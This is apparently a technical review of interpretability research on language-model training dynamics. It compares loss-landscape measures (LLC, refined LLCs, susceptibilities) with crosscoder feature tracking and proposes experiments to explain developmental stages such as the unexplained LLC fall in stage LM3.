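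Between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation between changes in steepness and changes in the effect of removing a component was 0.51. Most of this correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When the team replaced each component's removal curve with the median curve for all components, the correlation was still 0.50. The correlation was also nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56), so it could not have been used to find the circuit.

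A second measure counts constrained directions, so it is closer to the LLC. Its changes tracked the effect of removing a component moderately well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a component in the circuit gains influence by strengthening directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. An LLC curve might therefore stay flat while an existing mechanism becomes much more important.

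One measure did track each component's own effect, with a correlation of 0.97. It is the amount the predictions change when the component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. The agreement is unsurprising, since changing the output slightly is much like removing a small part of the component.

The study comes close to pairing landscape measurements with internal structure on the same checkpoints of one language model, but it tracks components rather than features and doesn't look for stage boundaries. Its results may depend on the artificial task. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64 on bracket strings. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

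### Responses to single tokens

Susceptibilities go further than refined LLCs by measuring how a component responds to individual tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

As in LLC estimation, a sampler moves the weights randomly around the checkpoint. Here φ_C is the rise in average loss from moving only the weights of C, ℓ_xy is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

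Suppose φ_C is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in three samples, while the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The covariance is about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is −0.0013. Changes that damage the component's overall performance damage this prediction even more, so the component probably helps make it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". When the susceptibility is positive, damaging the component tends to make the token more likely, which they call "suppression".

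Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility χ is approximately the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the token becomes more common in that context. *Patterning* (2026) proposes using this relationship in reverse, to find changes in the training data that would produce a desired change in the model's structure.

Baker and colleagues measured how each head of the small language model responded to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They put the responses in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head, and ran principal component analysis on each layer separately. The first component accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It is nearly uniform across heads and mainly separates the starts of words from their ends. The second component separates the induction circuit's heads, three in the first layer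 and two in the second, from all the others, which have the opposite sign.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups and the analysis picked out the circuit in both layers and in all four training runs. But the component accounts for only 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second. Baker and colleagues could recognise it because earlier research had identified the circuit's heads and they had defined six types of token in advance, including induction patterns. The third component was harder to interpret. Earlier research had linked three of its five positive heads to bracket matching, but the role of at least one other was unclear.

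### The spacing fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these responses through training. They measured susceptibilities at four checkpoints of the same model, each at or near the end of an LLC stage. They then plotted the tokens with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into a picture and keeps neighbouring points together where possible.

The tokens form a long, thin shape. At step 900, different types of token were mixed along its length. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the shape thickened as induction patterns moved to one side. Over the same period, the share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent, so the thickening wasn't merely an effect of the flattening.

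The picture also shows a structure that nobody was looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (such as spaces and newlines) had separated from the body, and it later rejoined as what the team calls the spacing fin. Tokens further out along the fin follow longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the model keeps some kind of count. This is the best counterexample to the claim that landscape measures can't name what formed, because the measurement revealed both a new structure and the kind of input it handles.

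Even so, the team named the spacing fin by looking at the texts. They had coloured the points by predefined token types, including spacing tokens, and then examined how many spaces came before each point. They do not have a complete explanation of how the model counts spaces, and the structure may be spread across many heads. The term "spacing fin" therefore refers to a group of inputs that the model treats alike, rather than to a mechanism like the induction circuit. The fin may also be less prominent with a tokenizer that produces fewer separate spaces.

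### Clusters that match SAE features

*Towards Spectroscopy* applies the method to a larger model and groups tokens without using predefined types. The researchers measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M responded to 780,000 tokens from 13 datasets. They found 510 clusters, which are groups of tokens with many close neighbours inside the group and few outside it.

The clusters reflect a token's function as well as its identity. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote a label for each cluster from example texts, and the researchers checked the labels.

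Of the clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) match an SAE feature from Pythia-70M. Susceptibilities come from changing weights and SAE features come from recording activations, so the two methods could easily have grouped tokens in unrelated ways. They often agree, even across two models, which is good evidence that many of the clusters reflect real patterns.

The researchers searched 98,304 SAE features, 32,768 in each of three layers, and recorded at most one match per cluster. They matched at most 0.3 percent of the features to a cluster, and the study wasn't designed to estimate how many others have a match. The match rate therefore does not mean that half of a model's features are visible in its loss landscape.

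With so many candidate features, some clusters could also match for trivial reasons. The matched features are rarely active on other clusters. But some clusters contain a single token in one kind of context, and a feature that responds to that token in any context might match. Repeating the comparison with tokens grouped only by identity would show how much of the match rate this explains.

A cluster with no matching SAE feature may still be real. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several SAE features, so a cluster may reflect one pattern while the strongest features reflect others. The difference between the models could also hide matches. The same clustering method found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M, so researchers could repeat the comparison within that model.

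A more basic concern is that these measurements may not describe the landscape close to the trained network's weights. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, under standard settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. If the same happens in Pythia-14M, the clusters would still be interpretable but would reflect a much wider region of the landscape than the theory assumes.

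### Where the names come from

A defender of the original argument could say that researchers can name structures with these measures only because they add labels to the geometry. The division into heads comes from the architecture, the researchers chose the code dataset, and they identified the spacing fin by reading the tokens. Relabelling supports this reply. If we permute the vocabulary and rearrange the weights to match, every susceptibility keeps its value and the same examples fall into the same clusters, but the texts change, and so do the names based on them.

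*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for simple programs. The machines read a string of letters (A and B) or digits (0 and 1) and accept it if it contains an A or a 0. Each machine follows a table of rules, and allowing random errors in the rules gives it a smooth loss landscape. Its susceptibility matrix has a row for each input and a column for each rule.

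Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout one machine's rules produces a second machine in which two internal states have traded roles. If the set-up treats letters and digits alike, the second machine's matrix is the first's with its rows and columns reordered, so without row and column labels, nobody could tell which machine was which.

The matrix does contain information about how a machine works. Some machines send accepted and rejected inputs through separate internal states. Snikkers and colleagues prove that certain blocks of such a machine's matrix have a rank of at most 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two patterns. Reordering rows and columns within a block doesn't change its rank. Among the machines they tested, only those with this design had blocks of such low rank, so the ranks were enough to identify it. Finding the blocks requires knowing which inputs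 the machine accepts, but not what A or 0 stands for. Detailed landscape measures can therefore reveal how a computation is organised, at least in these small programs, but not what it is about.

A formula in *Towards Spectroscopy* separates the contributions of the texts and the model. It expresses the responses of all components to a token as

χ_xy = Σ_k s_k(xy) r_k − r̄.

Each k is a pattern in the data, or strictly a pair of patterns, one in contexts and one in continuations. The weight s_k(xy) measures how far the pattern explains why y follows x, and depends only on the data. The vector r_k is the model's response to the pattern, and r̄ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they get similar responses and tend to form clusters. Computing the patterns exactly would require the true probability of every continuation in the language,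 so in practice researchers infer them by reading the texts in each cluster.

However, labels alone don't produce the clusters. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the usual sampler with one that ignores the loss and adds Gaussian noise to the weights. With the same tokens and components, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The control still involves some geometry because it measures how the loss changes as the weights move, so the landscape may contribute more than the difference between the two results suggests.

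Crosscoder features depend on labels too. Ge and colleagues learned what their features meant from the texts that activated them, or by checking them against rules for known types. Permuting the vocabulary and the weights together would leave the activations unchanged, so the crosscoder would learn the same dictionary. Whichever internal measurement researchers use, they have to compare it with inputs to find out what a feature is about. The methods differ in how much they offer for that comparison:

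| Measure | Result at each checkpoint | What researchers can compare with texts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model LLC | One number | Nothing smaller than the whole model |
| Refined LLCs | One number for each chosen component and dataset | Datasets chosen in advance |
| Susceptibilities | One number for each component and token, about 25 million for Pythia-14M | Groups of tokens that produce similar responses |
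| Crosscoder | One vector for each feature, up to 98,304 for Pythia-160M | The texts that activate each feature |

The original argument therefore holds for a single LLC curve, which has no parts that researchers could match with particular texts. It is weaker against measures that record responses to particular data. Researchers can use susceptibilities to group inputs, link the groups to attention heads and form a hypothesis about what a new structure handles. But unlike crosscoder features, susceptibilities don't provide a direction in the activations that researchers could remove or strengthen to test the hypothesis.

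## How pairing the two could explain a transition

To explain a transition, researchers need to know when it happened and what formed or vanished, and they need evidence that the new structure caused the change in loss or behaviour. They can get the timing from a curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and a list of changed features from a crosscoder, but the causal evidence requires an intervention.

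| Part of the explanation | From the loss landscape | From feature tracking |
|---|---|---|
| When | Stage boundaries, found without knowing the structure in advance | An onset date for each feature |
| What | The component or kind of text affected, if researchers use refined LLCs | The features that formed, changed or faded, and the texts that activate them |
| Cause | Nothing directly | Directions that researchers can remove or suppress |

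If researchers remove a structure from a trained model and the model performs worse, they know it now needs that structure. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the ability developed because the structure formed. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the structure's formation during training.

Angelica Chen and colleagues came close to a full explanation in a 2024 study of masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. During a sharp drop in the loss, attention heads began to follow grammatical relations. Hoogland and colleagues note that two measures of the model's complexity spiked at the same time. When Chen's team suppressed this attention structure, the model acquired the related grammatical ability later. They therefore dated the transition, identified a structure that formed during it and tested that structure's causal effect. However,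 the structure is a pattern of attention rather than a set of features, and neither complexity measure is the LLC.

### Checkpoints chosen by accuracy and activations

The nearest precedent that uses features is *Crosscoding Through Time*, in which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut find transitions, compare features across them, and estimate when each feature begins to matter. They studied Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, which each have about a billion parameters. The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi". The tests for Pythia and OLMo contained 3,577 such items.

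To find transitions, the team plotted accuracy on this task across checkpoints. They also measured how similar the middle-layer activations were between every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activations changed markedly over the same period. From such plots they chose four checkpoints per model:

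| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

At 2 million tokens per step, the Pythia checkpoints are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The burst that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 falls between steps 512 and 2,000, so these checkpoints can't show the order of events within it.

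For each model, the team trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs of checkpoints and on the last three together. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on activations from 400 million tokens. Replacing Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The size of the last increase suggests that the dictionary leaves out some of what the final model uses, so the list of late features is probably incomplete. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one checkpoint.

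### When a feature begins to matter

A decoder norm indicates whether a feature is present, but the model may not yet use the feature for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate each feature's indirect effect. They start from

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct),

which is lower when the model favours the correct verb more strongly. The indirect effect (IE) is the change in m when the feature's coefficient is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.1, so m is −1.39. If removing a feature makes both probabilities 0.2, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.39. A positive value means that the feature supports the correct answer.

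The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|,

where the sum runs over the checkpoints in the crosscoder. Effects of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give shares of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the team used integrated gradients, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients at ten points between each feature's normal value and zero.

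Some of the results for Pythia-1B were:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The early model relied more on features for particular word fragments, and the later model relied more on features for grammatical classes. The team described each feature from the texts that activated it, without seeing its relative indirect effect, so knowing when a feature mattered could not have influenced its description. Many features mattered only at the final checkpoint, although accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, the most important features for different languages overlapped more at 341 billion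 tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both. A detector based on accuracy alone would miss these later changes.

To check the measure, the team removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at the two checkpoints of each pair. The relative indirect effect ranked the features in almost the same order as this comparison did, with an average correlation of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. This mainly confirms that the gradient shortcut works, because the relative indirect effect is an estimate of the damage from removal.

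A similar ratio calculated from decoder norms is more informative, with average correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. The lowest correlation, 0.316, came from Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun. A feature's growth was then a poor guide to when it began to matter for this task.

The relative indirect effect doesn't show the sign or overall size of a feature's effect. Because it uses absolute values, a feature that harms the prediction at one checkpoint and helps it equally at another gets a share of 0.5 at each, the same as one that helps equally at both. A minor feature and a crucial one can also have the same shares. The "man" feature seems to matter, stop mattering and matter again. That change could be real, or the crosscoder may have represented the same property with another feature at 4 billion tokens.

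The dates also depend on the readout, because the indirect effect is a change in output probabilities. Early in training, a feature could be present and correct but have almost no indirect effect until the readout can use it. Recomputing the effects with a later readout could check for this, but the result may be hard to interpret. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's final readout to its hidden states from step 1,000, accuracy on verb agreement rose from 80 to 92.5 percent. When they first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout's directions as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent.

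### What would change if the LLC chose the checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints partly by shifts in activations, so they were likely to find changed features. An LLC curve does not depend on the agreement task or on comparing activations, so if feature changes were concentrated between its boundaries, that would be stronger evidence that the two methods detect the same event. The comparison would also need control windows from elsewhere in training, with the same number of checkpoints.

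The LLC could also help researchers find changes for which nobody has written a test, including stages in which the LLC falls. Researchers would then not know in advance which task to use for measuring indirect effects, but they could compare the model's predictions at the start and end of a stage and collect the tokens whose predictions improved most. Hoogland and colleagues made such comparisons for their language model and found, for example, that it got better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance in a text across the two stages in which the induction circuit formed. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers should choose the tokens from one set of texts and measure the indirect effects on another.

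Bayazit and colleagues describe their method as complementary to POLCA, which finds transitions in the losses of individual examples. The case for pairing crosscoders with the LLC is similar, because in both pairings one method locates a change and the other describes it.

### An LLC for a single feature

Researchers have also approached the problem from the other direction, by starting with a feature and measuring its loss landscape. The forum study *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* (2024) does this by replacing the model's usual loss. Let f(w) be the strength of a feature on a text when the model has weights w, counted as zero unless it exceeds one standard deviation. If w* are the trained weights, the new loss is the average over texts of

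(f(w) − f(w*))².

The LLC of this loss measures how tightly the weights must be constrained for the model to keep computing the feature. It depends only on weights that contribute to the feature, so later layers have no effect.

The study compared 500 SAE features from layer 9 of GPT-2 small with 500 random directions. The features had a mean LLC of 60.7 (standard deviation 15.2), and the random directions had a mean of 21.9 (standard deviation 2.5). A single cut-off separated the two groups with an error rate of 0.4 percent. A second version of the LLC, which measures how changes in the feature affect the model's predictions, separated the groups less well, with means of 52.7 and 47.8 and an error rate of 8.5 percent.

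The difference is clear, but its meaning is uncertain. A random direction mixes many features, so one could equally expect it to depend on more weights and have a higher LLC. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers agreed that the result was not obvious and wrote that they had not been sure what to expect.

The difference might also come partly from scale. All the directions had length 1, but activations vary more along some directions than others. Greater variation makes the new loss steeper, which can raise a localised LLC estimate even if the true LLC stays the same. Researchers could test this by comparing features with random directions along which activations vary just as much as they do along the features. Averages of several SAE features would be another control, since they lie in the same part of activation space without being features themselves.

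A much simpler test did almost as well, with an error rate of 1 percent. It replaces a feature with its average value and measures how much the predictions change on the 16 texts where the feature is strongest. Among the SAE features, however, the correlation between this test's scores and the LLC was only 0.47, so the LLC may contain information that the simpler test misses.

These estimates all come from one finished model. The post suggests relating a feature's LLC to the step at which the model learns it, but no later study appears to have done so. The idea is attractive because the new loss is zero at the current weights by definition, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of it. This removes the main theoretical objection to estimating the LLC during training.

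A crosscoder could supply the feature's direction at each checkpoint. Before the feature forms, this direction should score about the same as a random one. A rise towards the level typical of features would show when the weights became committed to computing it. The study made 500 estimates in about 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 24 GPU seconds each. At that rate, following 500 features through 32 checkpoints of a similar model would take about 107 GPU hours.

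### A combined procedure

Nobody appears to have carried out the procedure proposed below. The small language model of Hoogland and colleagues is a good place to start because it takes little compute to train and its LLC stages are already known. Its learning rate is also constant, so warm-up can't explain any match between stage boundaries and feature changes. The resource estimates below are rough and apply to that model.

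1. Train five runs with different random seeds, and save a checkpoint every 10 steps. Each run takes about six GPU hours. The weights for 5,000 checkpoints fill about 60 gigabytes per run. At a few steps, also save the state of the optimiser so that training can restart from there.

2. Estimate the LLC curve for every run and find the stage boundaries. The original team spent about 200 GPU hours on one detailed curve, but only about 2 TPU hours on each additional run, for which they used fewer chains. Fix the boundaries before looking at any features.

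3. Choose about 32 checkpoints around each stage of interest, and the same number in two control windows that are equally long in log time. For the stage from step 6,500 to 8,500, the end is 1.31 times the start. Suitable controls would run from step 3,000 to 3,920 and from step 25,000 to 32,700. The dense checkpoints already exist, so this step costs nothing extra.

4. Fit crosscoders to the activations after each of the two layers, with three random seeds per layer and window. For one stage and two controls, that makes 18 crosscoders. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU for three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. The small model's activations have only 256 dimensions, so in proportion to the size of the crosscoder, 32 checkpoints with 2,048 features should take about 2 hours, and all 18 about 36 hours.

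5. Record each feature's onset, decline and rotation using thresholds chosen in advance. Leave a few checkpoints out of the fitting and check that the dictionary can also reconstruct those, as He and colleagues did for Pythia-160M. The computing cost is negligible, but someone has to read the texts that activate the features.

6. Test whether the feature changes follow the boundaries more closely than chance would allow. Besides shifting the boundaries in time, researchers could compare the features of one run with the boundaries of another. If the two are linked, features should fit the boundaries of their own run best. Five runs allow 120 pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120. The test works only if the boundaries fall at different steps in different runs. It takes minutes.

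7. Remove the new features from the model at the end of the stage and see how much of the improvement disappears. This requires only running the model on test texts, which should take less than an hour.

8. Restart training from the beginning of the stage while suppressing the new features, and see whether the changes in loss and LLC still occur. Training for 2,000 steps takes about 15 minutes. An LLC estimate with the original settings uses 4,000 batches, compared with 50,000 for the whole training run, so each estimate takes about half an hour. Ten estimates for each of three restarts would take about 15 hours.

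The whole procedure would need about 280 GPU hours and 8 TPU hours, and most of that would go on the detailed LLC curve.

For step 7, a useful summary is the share of the improvement that depends on the new features:

R = (L_removed − L_end) / (L_start − L_end).

If the loss fell by 0.18 during the stage, and removing the features raises it by 0.12, R is 0.67. A high R isn't enough by itself to explain the transition, because removing any active features can raise the loss. R can exceed 1 if the new features have replaced older ones that the model no longer has.

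Researchers therefore also need to remove comparable features from outside the stage. He et al. give an example of this control. They used half of their test items to select eight readout features that supported verb agreement in Pythia-1B, then tested these features on the other half. Removing the eight features reduced accuracy from 90 to 48.7 percent. When they removed random features of similar strength and frequency, accuracy was 93.1 percent.

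Step 7 tests whether the model depends on the features once they exist, and step 8 tests whether their formation caused the transition. Barez and colleagues call experiments like step 8 forked runs: several continuations of training start from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor. One continuation would suppress the new features, one would suppress random directions, and one would change nothing. The network might form the same feature along another direction, so researchers would have to fit a crosscoder to the altered run too to check for this. If the features don't form but the LLC still changes at the expected time, the features did not cause the change.

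The procedure should also be practical for a larger model. Researchers would have to retrain it to get closely spaced checkpoints, but they could stop early. The first 4,000 steps of Pythia-160M require roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about 18 hours on one A100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. With the same number of sampling steps and tokens as for the small model, one LLC estimate would take a little under an hour. Ji and colleagues cite work that applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

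### The unexplained fall in stage LM3

Stage LM3 of the small language model is a good first case because the LLC fell by 1.57 while the model was improving and forming previous-token heads. That corresponds to a net loss of about three constrained directions in weight space. The model probably gained some constrained directions for the new heads and lost slightly more elsewhere. Because the net loss is so small, even a modest change could explain it.

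The size of the fall is also a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues, who studied the same kind of model, trust LLC estimates to rank attention heads correctly but don't guarantee that the values are accurate. But the stage appeared in all five runs, so random noise in a single estimate is unlikely to have caused the fall.

At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts a different record of features:

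| Explanation | What a crosscoder should find | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Features merge | Several narrow features fade as one broader feature appears, active on the same texts | Confirm that the broader feature was absent before |
| Heads begin to coordinate | Features for simple phrases weaken in the first layer, while features for more complex patterns appear in the second | Disrupt only the signal between the two layers |
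| Heads specialise | Most features persist, but each depends on fewer heads | Remove heads one at a time before and after the stage |
| Weights collapse | Features vanish without replacement, with little effect on the loss | Look for weights that have shrunk to nearly zero |
| The gradient grows | No particular change in features | Compare the gradients at steps 6,500 and 8,500 |

Merging features would lower the LLC if one general feature needs fewer constrained weights than several narrow ones. For example, the model might replace separate features for "follows 'the'" in different kinds of text with one that works in all of them. Researchers could use the feature-targeted LLC to check whether the merged feature needs fewer constrained directions than the narrow features did together. Feature splitting in the crosscoder could look like merging, so they should also check that the pattern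 persists when the dictionary size changes.

Wang and colleagues' refined LLC measurements give some support to the idea that heads began to coordinate. The team had expected coordination around LM3, because a two-layer model's behaviour starts to diverge from a one-layer model's there. However, the second-layer multigram heads began to read more from the output of these first-layer heads only in LM4. The team's examples of phrases moving from the first layer to the second also come from after step 8,500. Coordination may have started in LM3, but most of the evidence for it comes too late to explain the fall.

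In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the LLC also fell as heads specialised. Specialisation could free weights that were previously used for other functions. A crosscoder trained on the activations between layers might miss this, because the features could stay the same while different heads produce them. Testing this explanation therefore depends more on removing heads than on tracking when features appear.

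The idea of collapsing weights comes from the regression model, where many normalisation weights shrank towards zero as the LLC fell. In the language model, the vectors that encode each token's position also became simpler. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2 percent of their variance. But the LLC was rising until then, so this could explain the later fall only if the simplification continued, or if the rest of the model began to use it afterwards.

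Researchers should check the gradient first because this takes the least computation. If a larger gradient fully accounts for the fall, there may be no simplification to explain. If it doesn't, refined LLCs for the 16 heads could show where the fall is concentrated, and therefore which layer's features to examine first. More than one explanation may be right, since the whole-model estimate combines everything that happens during the stage.

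### When the two records disagree

A stage boundary with no new features would not by itself be evidence against the LLC, because these boundaries are pauses between changes. A more serious failure would be a stage in which the LLC changes substantially while the crosscoder shows the same set of features. This mismatch could have several explanations. The crosscoder might cover the wrong layer or be too small to capture rare features, which researchers can test by fitting larger dictionaries at more layers. Existing features might have rotated, which researchers can check in the crosscoder itself. The weights might also have become less constrained without altering the activations.

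If none of these accounts for the result, the boundary may be an artefact of the estimator. Forked runs can test this independently. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers restarted training from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Restarts from early checkpoints could end in separate low-loss regions, while restarts from later ones tended to end at solutions joined by a straight path along which the loss does not rise. If a run settles into a region at an LLC boundary, pairs of restarts from just after the boundary should be connected in this way more often than pairs from well before it. If they are not, that would be some evidence that the boundary has no consequences for training.

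The opposite failure is a burst of features with no LLC boundary nearby. This could happen if many features form at a steady rate, which would make the LLC rise without a pause. The effects of different features on the LLC might also cancel, or the features might matter too little to register in an estimate for the whole model. Refined LLCs would help detect cancellation, and weighting each feature by its indirect effect would show whether the burst was important. If an important burst still had no counterpart in the loss landscape, the LLC would be a poor guide to where to look for features.

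Researchers can also create agreement by choosing windows after seeing the results. If they examine ten independent windows and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent. To avoid this, they could use two of the five runs to choose the plateau rule's settings and the onset thresholds, then test on the other three.

The same precaution applies to the explanations for LM3. "Merging" could describe many patterns of fading and emerging features, so it needs to be defined before anyone looks at the data. For example, the definition could require the new feature to be active on at least 80 percent of the texts that activated the features it replaces.

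Barez and colleagues call the evidence so far for the LLC as a detector "largely retrospective". Researchers find a stage after training and then match it to an event, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. The same is true of most internal warning signs. Stecher and colleagues report that they can use the texts that activate Pythia's early features to identify which ones the model later depends on, before the features' directions have settled. They too analyzed finished runs, but their result suggests that feature tracking could also contribute to a forecast.

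In the small language model, researchers could predict which features will form before they do. They can recognise a plateau only after the curve starts to move again, so they might identify the boundary at step 8,500 by about step 9,000. The next stage lasts until step 17,000, which leaves time to record their predictions. Training takes less than a minute per 100 steps, but a detailed LLC estimate takes about half an hour, so they would have to pause training or run the estimates in parallel.

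Predicting induction features in this model would be too easy, because earlier runs already showed what comes next. A harder test would use a model with another architecture or different training data, whose stages nobody has yet matched to structures.
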